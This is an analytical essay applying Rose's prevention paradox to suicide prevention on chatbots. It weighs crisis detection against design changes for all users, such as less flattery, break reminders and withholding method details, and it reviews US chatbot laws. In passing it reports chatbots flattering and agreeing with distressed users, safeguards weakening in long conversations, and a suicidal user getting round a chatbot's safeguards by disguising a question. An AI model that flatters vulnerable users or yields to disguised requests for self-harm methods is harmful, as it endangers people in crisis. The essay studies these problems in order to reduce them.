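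Most people in a population would be fine without a preventive measure, so they have little reason to take part, and even a small risk can outweigh the small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore wanted strong evidence of safety before everyone was given something new, such as a drug, but was more willing to presume safety when a measure removed an unnatural exposure, such as smoke. By that rule, a company would need less evidence of safety to stop its chatbot from encouraging delusions than to make it ask every user about their mood.

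Rose thought many diseases would need both strategies for a long time, but that finding and controlling the causes of incidence should come first. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, worry that generative AI favours the individual strategy instead. A system that tailors advice to each drinker can take into account that alcohol is cheap and plentiful in the drinker's neighbourhood, but it can only adjust its advice. They call this the "algorithmic prevention paradox", in which targeting becomes ever more precise while the causes of incidence remain unchanged. This seems right about the price of alcohol, but it is less true of harm that comes from the chatbot itself, because the company controls the chatbot's replies and can change them for everyone.

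### Two claims with the same name

A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose's best-known example is Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and therefore 51% of the babies with the syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over had a risk of 13 to 35 per 1,000, but they had only 1% of the births and 13% of the cases.

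Many writers call this the prevention paradox, but Rose used the name for a different claim, which he had published in a 1981 article on heart disease. He argued that a measure that does a great deal for a population "offers little to each participating individual". Seat belts save many lives, yet almost everyone who fastens one would have arrived safely without it. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* presents the two claims as the same idea.

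The prevention paradox combines two claims, that most cases come from people at ordinary risk and that a preventive measure does little for each person it covers. Either can be true without the other, as two hypothetical cases show. If dirty water gives a fifth of a city's people cholera every year, and the risk is spread fairly evenly, most cases come from people at ordinary risk, but clean water does a lot for each of them. If 1% of drivers have 90% of the fatal crashes, a seat-belt law does little for the average driver, even though most cases come from the few at high risk.

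The claim that each person benefits only slightly is almost certainly true of suicide prevention among chatbot users, because suicide is rare. Suppose there are 800 million users, and their suicide rate matches the world rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. A design change that prevented 1% of those suicides, a figure invented for illustration, would save about 720 lives a year but lower each user's yearly risk by less than one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to side effects. If the change also caused one extra death per million users each year, it would cancel the benefit, and nobody would notice those deaths without looking for them.

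Whether most cases come from the many people at low risk is an empirical question. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues tested it for dementia in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* (2024), using health records that covered 29 years for some 30,000 people in Norfolk, England. They tried five ways of scoring risk from age, lifestyle, genes and similar information. With each method, the 20% of people with the highest scores accounted for at most 32% of later cases.

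The prevention paradox does not always hold. When many cases arise in the high-risk group, targeting that group may be more efficient, according to *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*. For instance, if a fifth of a population has 20 times the risk of everyone else, that fifth produces 83% of the cases.

Even people who know Rose's work well find it hard to apply. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk about population strategies and then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway. He asked why the police didn't go after boy-racers. John doesn't think this is simply irrational, because people have moral reasons both to protect those in most danger and to do the most good overall, and these reasons can conflict. A company that reads a user's plan to die has a duty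 to that user even if most suicides occur among people it never flags.

### Suicide after a first attempt

The best-known evidence that Rose's point about numbers applies to suicide comes from Sweden. *Method of attempted suicide as predictor of subsequent successful suicide* (Runeson, Tidemalm and colleagues, 2010) followed 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt between 1973 and 1982. By the end of 2003, 5,740 of them had died by suicide. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (Turner, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the figures.

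About 84% of the cohort had attempted suicide by poisoning, and 10.5% of them later died by suicide, compared with 18.6% of those who had used other methods. But the poisoning group was so much larger that it accounted for 74% of the deaths. More than half of the 700 people whose method had the worst prognosis died by suicide, but they made up only 7% of the deaths.

Turner and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop reserving care for patients they label high-risk and instead offer a standard course of care to everyone who arrives after a suicide attempt or in a suicidal crisis. An Australian service that did this had 35% fewer return visits for suicide attempts among the patients it covered, but staff struggled to complete every part of the care as patient numbers grew.

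This evidence supports Rose's claim only within a group already at high risk. Everyone in the cohort had attempted suicide, and a 10.5% chance of dying by suicide is far above the risk in the general population. The study therefore shows that doctors should not ignore patients on the ward who seem to be at lower risk, but it can't show that most suicides occur among people who have given no sign of danger.

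The pattern was also weaker soon after the attempt. In the first year, people who had used other methods died by suicide at 4.3 times the rate of those who had taken poison, compared with 1.8 times over the whole period. The poisoning group accounted for 55% of deaths in that year, compared with 74% overall. A crisis detector is meant to find people in danger now, so the first-year figures are probably the better guide.

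### How much riskier flagged users would have to be

A short formula gives the share of cases that come from a flagged group. Suppose a detector flags a share *p* of users, and their risk of suicide is *R* times that of the rest. If each unflagged user has a risk of *r*, the flagged users produce *p* × *R* × *r* cases per user and the others produce (1 − *p*) × *r*. The *r* cancels, which leaves

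share of cases from flagged users = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

The flagged group accounts for half of the cases when *pR* = 1 − *p*, so it accounts for most of them only when *R* exceeds (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. The smaller the group, the greater its risk has to be. The table applies this formula to the examples above and to REACH VET, the programme in American veterans' hospitals. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports the programme's figures for the 30 days after a flag.

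| Group singled out | Share of population | Risk compared with the rest (*R*) | *R* needed for half of cases | Actual share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers of 40 and over (Down's syndrome) | 1% | 15 | 99 | 13% |
| Top fifth on the best dementia score | 19.8% | 1.9 | 4.1 | 32% |
| Swedish patients who had not taken poison (suicide) | 16.2% | 1.8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| REACH VET patients (suicide) | 0.1% | 19.3 | 999 | 1.9% |
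| REACH VET patients (suicide or attempt) | 0.1% | 170 | 999 | 14.5% |

None of these groups is close to its tipping point. REACH VET was designed to predict deaths, but it did far better when the outcome included attempts. It also did worse in use than in development, when McCarthy and colleagues found that the top 0.1% of patients by predicted risk had died by suicide at 30 times the average rate for all patients.

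For ChatGPT, the obvious value of *p* is 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who write openly about suicidal plans or intent. The tipping point is then an *R* of about 666. The last column of the next table gives the suicide rate that flagged users would need to have if the rate among all users were 9 per 100,000 a year. These figures are illustrative because they treat OpenAI's estimate as the share flagged and apply the world's suicide rate to ChatGPT's users.

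| *R* | Share of suicides from flagged users | Suicides per 100,000 flagged users a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 90 |
| 100 | 13% | 780 |
| 300 | 31% | 1,900 |
| 666 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 3,600 |

An *R* of 100 would make flagged users about as likely to die by suicide as the men Pokorny judged at high risk. An *R* of 666 would make their risk about equal to that of psychiatric patients in their first week out of hospital. *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* reports a pooled suicide rate of 2,950 per 100,000 a year for those patients. It is hard to believe that 1.2 million people a week are in that much danger on average, though some of them surely are. If their average risk is lower than that, most suicides among ChatGPT's users come from people who did not write openly about suicide that week. This is a guess based on other populations, and nobody seems to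 have published a value of *R* for any chatbot.

The answer also depends on the period after a flag over which deaths are counted. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* found that the suicide rate among Finnish patients was 6,062 per 100,000 a year in the first few days after discharge and 478 in the second year. If suicide risk is similarly concentrated just after a flag, *R* might be very high over the next three days but modest over the next twelve months.

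Many published ratios compare a group with the whole population rather than with everyone outside the group. For example, suicide rates just after psychiatric discharge are roughly 200 to 300 times the global average, according to *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*. The group's share of cases is then *p* times the ratio, or 30% to 45% for a group that makes up 0.15% of the population. Mistaking this ratio for *R* would give 23% to 31%.

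The rarer a sign is, the higher the relative risk must be for users who show it to account for half the cases of a later harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Those users would need about 1,430 times the risk of everyone else to account for half the cases.

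### Unflagged users are not all at low risk

False alarms lower *R* but do not necessarily lower the share of cases a detector reaches. Suppose users who write openly about suicide have 666 times the risk of others, and a filter with the error rates measured on Verily's own messages looks for them. It would flag about 0.95% of users, most of them wrongly, so *R* would fall to about 104. But the flagged group would still supply half of the cases, because it would contain nearly all of these higher-risk users. *R* therefore means little unless the company also publishes the share of users flagged.

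A more serious confusion arises when missed crises make a detector's failures look like Rose's pattern. In an invented example, 0.3% of users have 2,000 times the risk of everyone else, and the detector finds only half of them. Flagged users would then account for 43% of suicides and unflagged users for 57%, which looks like Rose's pattern even though 86% of the suicides would come from the small high-risk group. The company would need a better detector, or a way to reach users who only hint at a crisis, more than it would need to reduce the average user's risk.

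The REACH VET researchers call the patients outside their top 0.1% "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because some of them are still in great danger. To find out which situation a chatbot is in, researchers would have to read what unflagged users wrote before an attempt. If most had described their despair indirectly, the detector missed them, whereas if most had asked only about recipes and homework, Rose's explanation is more likely, although the danger some of them were in may have been obvious outside the chat.

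### How a company could measure *R*

A company that had linked its accounts to hospital and death records could compare outcomes for flagged and unflagged users over a fixed period, such as a week or a year. Without those links, it could use a much smaller study that starts from the cases. Researchers could ask people treated in hospital after a suicide attempt whether they had used ChatGPT in the week before, and whether they would let OpenAI check if its detector had flagged them. The company already knows *p*, so it could calculate *R* from the share of these patients it had flagged.

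If the detector had flagged 13% of such patients (52 of 400) and 0.15% of all users that week, *R* would be about 100. With a sample of that size, the true value could be anywhere from about 70 to 130, which is still well below 666. The study would leave out people who died, never reached a hospital or refused to take part, and those who refused might have written the most alarming messages.

Any such figure would measure the risk that remains after the company responds. If helpline banners and alerts prevent attempts, they lower the measured risk of the people who receive them, which would make the flags look less accurate. The REACH VET researchers considered the same problem and judged the effect minimal, because the programme had reduced recorded attempts by only 5% and had no measurable effect on deaths.

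### When every user gets the same model

Measuring *R* would show which users are in danger but not whether the chatbot caused the danger. Rose used smoking to explain why. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in their smoking. They would find differences in inherited susceptibility and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

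Rose also gave a real example. Within Scotland, local death rates from heart disease and stroke were unrelated to water softness, because all Scottish water is soft. Across Britain as a whole, where hardness varies a lot, towns with softer water had more of these deaths. He still called soft water only "possibly" harmful, since towns differ in many other ways.

If a chatbot gives everyone the same model, comparing its users with one another can't reveal a harm the model does to all of them. Similarly, a study within Scotland, where everyone drinks soft water, can't show whether soft water contributes to heart disease. Suppose the chatbot's tendency to agree with users makes despair slightly worse for all of them. Researchers comparing users who attempted suicide with users who didn't would find more depression, loneliness and earlier attempts in the first group, but no difference in the model.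 They might well conclude that the chatbot played no part and that the company should concentrate on vulnerable users.

Researchers can compare heavy chatbot users with light ones, but distress may itself lead people to use a chatbot more, so the comparison can't easily separate cause from effect. Comparing ChatGPT's users with Claude's has a similar weakness, because people choose which chatbot they use.

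Comparing versions of the same chatbot is more promising. OpenAI already does this for replies, and reported in October 2025 that an update had cut the share that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. That figure doesn't show whether users were any better off. When the company removed distress routing for free users, it could have compared the change in suicide attempts among them with the change among Plus subscribers. The result would have been hard to interpret, though, because the free users' standard model had also improved.

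A staggered release solves most of these problems if the company chooses at random who gets the new model first. Suppose half of 800 million users get it four weeks before the other half. At the world's suicide rate, there would be about 2,800 deaths in each half during those weeks, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8%. For suicide attempts, at the American rate that Ross and colleagues used, the detectable difference would be about 2%. Both figures are illustrations and assume the company could find out about every death or attempt. Detecting an effect that took months to develop would require a longer gap between the releases.

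Even a perfect staggered release can reveal only the effects of differences between the two versions. If the harm comes from something they share, such as being available at all hours and able to discuss one subject indefinitely, it will affect both groups of users equally. To detect that harm, researchers would have to compare users with people who have no chatbot, or follow places where chatbots arrived at different times. Those comparisons have the same weakness as Rose's comparison of towns, so they are better at suggesting a cause than at proving one.

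## Changing the chatbot for every user

A company that suspects that its chatbot makes all its users' despair slightly worse can change the model without identifying which users it has harmed. Companies have already made several such changes, and American states have begun to require more. Researchers have tested a few related design choices in randomised trials, but they measured loneliness, attachment or mood, not suicide attempts.

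### Which changes count

A simple test for a population-wide design change is whether the company could apply it to a user it knew nothing about. Withholding details of suicide methods from everyone passes. The model has to recognise the request, but it doesn't have to assess who is asking, so a novelist and someone in danger get the same answer. Break reminders for everyone also pass, because they depend only on elapsed time.

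A model trained to respond well to any distress is a mixed case, because every user gets the same model but its responses depend on what each person writes. It still has to notice the distress, but unlike a classifier, it has no fixed cut-off. It can respond to a faint hint with a little more care, to a clearer one with a question, and to an open statement with a helpline, so a small misjudgment usually does little harm.

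In 1983 the physician Robert Gordon divided prevention into universal measures for everyone, selective measures for groups at above-average risk, and indicated measures for individuals who already show signs of trouble. Safer defaults for teenagers are selective measures. They bring back a detection problem, because the company has to find out who is under 18. If the software gets a user's age wrong, an adult may lose features or a teenager may go unprotected.

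| Change | What decides who is affected | Population-wide? |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattery | Nothing | Yes |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Nothing, or time spent | Yes |
| Break reminders for everyone | Time spent | Yes |
| Withholding details of suicide methods | The question | Yes |
| Safer defaults for minors | Age | Only among minors |
| Better replies to distress | What the user writes, without a fixed cut-off | Partly |
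| Helpline banner | A detector | No |
| Alert to a trusted contact | A detector, then a reviewer | No |

### Making lethal means harder to reach

The best evidence that a measure applied to everyone can prevent suicide comes from restricting access to lethal means. Household gas in Britain once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Over the next decade suppliers switched to less toxic gas, and by 1975 these deaths had almost disappeared. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that yearly suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over that period, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

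Gas had accounted for roughly 2,300 suicides in 1963, and the total number of suicides fell by about 2,000, so most people apparently didn't switch to another method. This is probably because many suicidal crises are short, and someone who can't reach a method at the worst moment may survive until the crisis passes. The suppliers changed the gas in every home, including millions where nobody would ever have been in danger from it, so nobody had to identify the people at risk.

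A chatbot that withholds information about methods relies on the same principle, since even a short delay might be enough, but the analogy is fairly weak. Withholding information stops only people who don't already have it, whereas removing the poison also stopped people who knew about it. A user whom one chatbot refuses can also try a search engine or another chatbot within a minute. Users can also argue with a chatbot, and Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who, while suicidal, got round a chatbot's safeguards by disguising the reason for the question.

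Newspaper reporting may be a closer parallel. In 1987 newspapers in Vienna agreed to stop printing sensational stories about suicides on the underground railway. The psychiatrists Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck later reported that suicides and attempts on the railway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year. The numbers were small, and the agreement probably worked by discouraging imitation rather than by hiding facts. Still, the fall suggests that what people read can affect suicidal behavior even when the means remain available.

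Chatbots don't yet withhold this information consistently, and the GPT-5 models directly answered many of RAND's high-risk questions. The number of deaths a stricter policy would prevent is unknown, because nobody has measured how often people in danger rely on what a chatbot tells them.

### Better replies by default

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on improved replies. It compared the August 2025 release of GPT-5 with an update from that October. It also asked clinicians to compare the update with an older model, GPT-4o.

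| Subject | Fewer undesired replies in real use | Compliance on hard test conversations, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The test and real use roughly agree on suicide. Compliance on the test rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of 61%. They agree less well on psychosis and mania, where failures fell by 89% on the test but only by an estimated 65% in real use. Reporting only the test scores would have made that improvement look larger than it was for users.

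These figures measure the quality of replies, not harm to users. OpenAI wrote the standards for a good reply, and an automated grader produced the compliance scores. The company did not report whether users who received better replies felt better, sought help or attempted suicide less often. To estimate the improvement in real use, OpenAI also had to detect the relevant conversations. If its system found mostly open statements of distress, the 65% figure is weak evidence about replies to users who only hint at distress.

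Safeguards have tended to weaken in long conversations, but OpenAI estimated that its October models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In a harder test, Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. Opus 4.1 replied appropriately in 36% of these tests, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%. Anthropic has since replaced these models, but the test is useful because it checks whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

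Some evidence suggests that a well-designed conversation can reduce distress. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot built to challenge people's beliefs about a breakup. Seven days after a single session, participants were less distressed than people who had only answered questionnaires, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Because the comparison group had no conversation, the trial can't show that challenging people's beliefs works better than simply listening, or that this chatbot does more good than ChatGPT. Some participants valued the trial chatbot's directness, but others found it uncomfortable.

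### Less flattery and agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. As a result, chatbots learn to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. This could be dangerous for someone who says that their family would be better off without them. A good therapist would acknowledge the pain and gently question the belief, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, whereas a sycophantic chatbot might accept the belief along with the pain.

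*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how flattery affects people in conflict with someone else. Those who read sycophantic replies to a hypothetical chat were 28% less willing to repair the conflict than those who read other replies. In a live chat, the difference was 10%. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect. The finding matters for crises because trouble with someone close was the most common kind of crisis in Ajmani and colleagues' survey. However, the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did or how distressed they became.

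Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examined how 15 features of chatbot design affected young adults' use. Validation was the only feature whose influence differed significantly between people who felt dependent on chatbots and people who didn't. This is a correlation, and with 15 features one such difference could be chance, but it fits the experiments.

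Reducing flattery makes a chatbot somewhat less warm. Anthropic reported that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in simulated conversations. When the same models took over older real conversations, they corrected course appropriately only 10% (Opus), 16.5% (Sonnet) and 37% (Haiku) of the time. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback. Users could find that pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus.

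### Less companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of chatbot warmth. The researchers adjusted an open model from Meta by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal calculations. This let them precisely control how strongly the model tried to form a relationship with the user or avoid one. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which varied in warmth, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

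The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People who talked to the warmer versions also became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points averaged over the month, and this difference grew over time. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is very small. Making a chatbot less warm would therefore probably reduce attachment, but it would not make the average user noticeably less depressed within a month.

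An average can hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues regard it as a sign of dependency when people come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a cooler one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, some people will fit it by chance over four weeks, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

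Attachment was highest at moderate warmth, because people found the warmest version off-putting. A company that toned down an extremely warm chatbot might therefore make its users more attached. The typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the version that produced the most attachment, so cooling it further should reduce attachment, but warming it slightly would increase it.

Other trials have found small or no effects on loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI. After they adjusted for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voices led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment partly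 undoes the randomisation. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to talk and may have talked longer because they were lonely. The trial had no group without a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot every day with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users wanted more social contact after one and two weeks, which doesn't support the fear that a chatbot quickly replaces people's interest in each other.

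Three or four weeks may be too short for harm to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and unhappiness may lead people to keep using companions.

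Companies have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots companionable. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform in which a persona designed to build a relationship with users increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time spent by about 11%.

### Time limits, breaks and reminders

Limiting session length could help by ending a conversation before the safeguards weaken, or by leaving more time for sleep and other people. None of the trials above randomly assigned people to a time limit, so the evidence is indirect. A limit could also take away the only company a person has late at night. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful, so a strict limit would need an exception for crises, which would require detecting them.

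Break reminders are a milder change. OpenAI has added them to long ChatGPT sessions, and California requires them every three hours for minors. Few people are likely to see a reminder that late. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user about 28, although their instructions called for only five. The reminders would mainly reach people who talk to a chatbot for hours, who may need them most but are probably the most practised at dismissing them. None of the trials described here tested whether people take the break.

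Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to keep users from trusting or depending on it as they would a person. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued against them in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that people who seek out a chatbot already know what it is, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. It could also make people who use a chatbot because they are lonely feel worse, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on the wording of reminders and whether reminders affect dependence.

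Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't establish that reminders hurt anyone, but experiments support the first part of the argument. After a month of conversations, most of Kirk and colleagues' participants still believed that AI isn't truly conscious, yet many had become attached to it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment with 2,400 people, found that a more humanlike chatbot seemed more human to users but no more conscious. If people can become attached to something they know is software, a notice that corrects their beliefs may not change the attachment.

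### What the laws require

American states have passed laws that combine duties that apply to every user with duties to detect users in crisis. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), the laws mostly cover "companion chatbots", but California and Washington define these by what a system can do, so their laws may also cover general-purpose chatbots. The table separates the two kinds of duty.

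| Law | Duties to all users, or to all minors | Duties that depend on detecting danger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services; report the number of referrals each year from July 2027 |
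| New York's companion law of 2025 | Say that the user is not talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Say that the chatbot is not human at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors; prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm | Identify signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, and refer the user |
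| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think otherwise; remind minors every three hours to take a break | Detect suicidal thoughts or intent, refer the user, and do more if they continue |
| California SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | Default time limits, no notifications and limited memory for minors; measures against excessive flattery and manipulation | Notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm |
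| New York's law for minors, from January 2027 | Ban 12 categories of unsafe features, including flattery | The 2025 law already requires detection |

Few of the universal duties in the older laws change how a chatbot replies. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), for example, requires only that every user be told they are not talking to a human. The newer laws go further, but mainly for minors. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists one exception in Tennessee, which since July has forbidden AI systems to present themselves to anyone as licensed mental health professionals.

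California's newest chatbot law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Only a parent can change the default settings it requires, and companies must assess the risks of a new companion chatbot before releasing it (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The following month, New York's governor signed a law that lets the attorney general sue companies for damages and have a chatbot shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

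The case for protecting minors is strong, because they have less experience and less control over their lives. But there is little evidence about these particular defaults. Kirk and colleagues studied adults, and the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 40 years old. Anthropic avoids the problem by requiring Claude.ai users to be at least 18, though it relies on users to state their age truthfully and on software to detect when they haven't.

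The duties to detect also affect where a company sets its threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000, so a missed referral could be expensive, but it sets no penalty for an unnecessary one. This encourages a low threshold, which does little harm when the response is a helpline number. SB 1119 gives families a similar right to sue when a company fails to notify parents, but a false alarm sent to parents is more serious. The bill's requirement of a "credible" and "imminent" threat should limit alerts, but neither word specifies a probability threshold.

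From 2027, California will publish reports that include the number of referrals. This is a count of flags, so readers can't tell from it how many flags were correct or how many crises a company missed. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require sensitivity, PPV or any outcome for users.

### When measures for everyone do harm

A rule for every user also affects people who need the opposite. A parent whose child has attempted suicide may ask which medicines in the house to lock away. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the danger of medicines would obstruct the measure with the best evidence behind it. Nurses, teachers and people trying to understand a relative's death may also need frank answers. Few of them would be in danger, and most would look elsewhere, but some might act on a worse source. A model can reduce this harm by withholding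 only the details that would help someone carry out an attempt and answering the rest.

New York's law for minors may create a similar conflict. According to the New York State Senate's text, a companion chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. It also may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Both rules make sense as limits on companionship, but unless an exception applies, the memory rule could stop a chatbot from remembering that a teenager was suicidal yesterday, the kind of information OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to keep. The rule on questions could make it less likely to ask a worried-sounding teenager whether they are safe.

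A cold chatbot can also hurt users. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Among those who did, 15.8% of people who had used the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A company that made its chatbot as distant as possible because of worries about attachment might therefore upset people who had opened up to it.

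A treatment that works for patients may do harm when it is given to everyone. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage emotions, is among the best-supported treatments for people who repeatedly harm themselves. In 2023 Lauren Harvey and colleagues reported on a course based on this therapy for about 1,000 Australian teenagers who had not been selected for being at risk. Afterwards, those who took the course reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than those who had ordinary lessons.

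Mindfulness lessons did no better in a much larger British trial of more than 8,000 pupils. Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported in 2022 that the lessons had not improved depression, well-being or behaviour a year later, and that a few secondary measures were slightly worse than with ordinary teaching. Many pupils hardly practised at home, perhaps because they had no problem for the exercises to solve. Some programmes for all pupils have worked, including one that reduced suicide attempts in a European trial, so these failures don't discredit the whole approach.

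A chatbot that taught every user coping skills, or regularly asked about their mood, would resemble these lessons. It might lead some people to dwell on feelings that would otherwise have passed. Reducing flattery or withholding dangerous details carries less of this risk because neither adds an exercise that most users don't need.

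## Whether changes for everyone prevent more harm than detection

Most of the design changes a company could make would help each user only slightly. The argument for preferring them to detection is that slight help for hundreds of millions of people may prevent more harm than substantial help for a few. It has four premises:

1. Most harm occurs among users whom no detector flags.
2. A design change reaches those users.
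3. It lowers their risk at least a little.
4. Its side effects are smaller than the gain.

The conclusion that a design change prevents more harm than detection doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose 87% of suicides occur among unflagged users and a change lowers everyone's risk by one part in a thousand, with no side effects. All four premises are then true, but detection would prevent more harm if it prevented two suicides in a thousand. Lowering risk "at least a little" is therefore not enough, and the reduction needed depends on how well detection works.

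### How large an effect a design change needs

Let *S* be the share of cases that come from the people a detector looks for, such as users who write openly about suicidal plans. The detector flags some of them (its sensitivity), some of those accept the help they get (uptake), and the help prevents some of their cases (effect). Therefore

share of cases that detection prevents = *S* × sensitivity × uptake × effect

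A design change matches detection if it cuts total cases by the product of *S*, sensitivity, uptake and effect. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, and a third of flagged users accept help that prevents 30% of their cases, so uptake times effect is 10%. If *S* is 13%, the design change has to cut cases by 1.2% (0.13 × 0.9 × 0.1) to match detection. If *S* is 60%, it has to cut them by 5.4%.

The table adds two values for uptake multiplied by effect, 1.6% and 20%. The 1.6% comes from the earlier illustration of a helpline banner, in which 16% of people in crisis used a service and the service prevented one attempt in ten. The 20% is the relative fall in the share of ED-SAFE patients who attempted suicide, including those who never took a phone call. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *S* for a chatbot and ED-SAFE measured attempts, not deaths.

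| Risk of the people the detector looks for, compared with other users | *S* | Break-even against a banner (1.6%) | Break-even at 10% | Break-even against ED-SAFE's programme (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 13% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 300 times | 31% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 666 times | 50% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 times | 60% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10.8% |

In every row, a design change that cut suicides by 1% would prevent more suicides than the banner but fewer than ED-SAFE's programme. The response to a flag therefore matters at least as much as how many cases come from flagged users. No chatbot company is known to offer flagged users anything like ED-SAFE's months of phone calls.

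### The users nobody flags

Most suicides probably occur among unflagged users, because flagged users would need about 666 times the risk of everyone else to account for half of the deaths. Surveys also suggest that many people with suicidal thoughts don't write about them to a chatbot. About one in five American high school students told a 2023 government survey that they had considered attempting suicide, according to AJMC (2026). By OpenAI's figure, 0.15% of users write openly about suicidal plans or intent each week, and even if they were different people every week, they would make up only 7.8% of users in a year. This comparison is loose because teenagers differ from other users and more people consider suicide than plan it.

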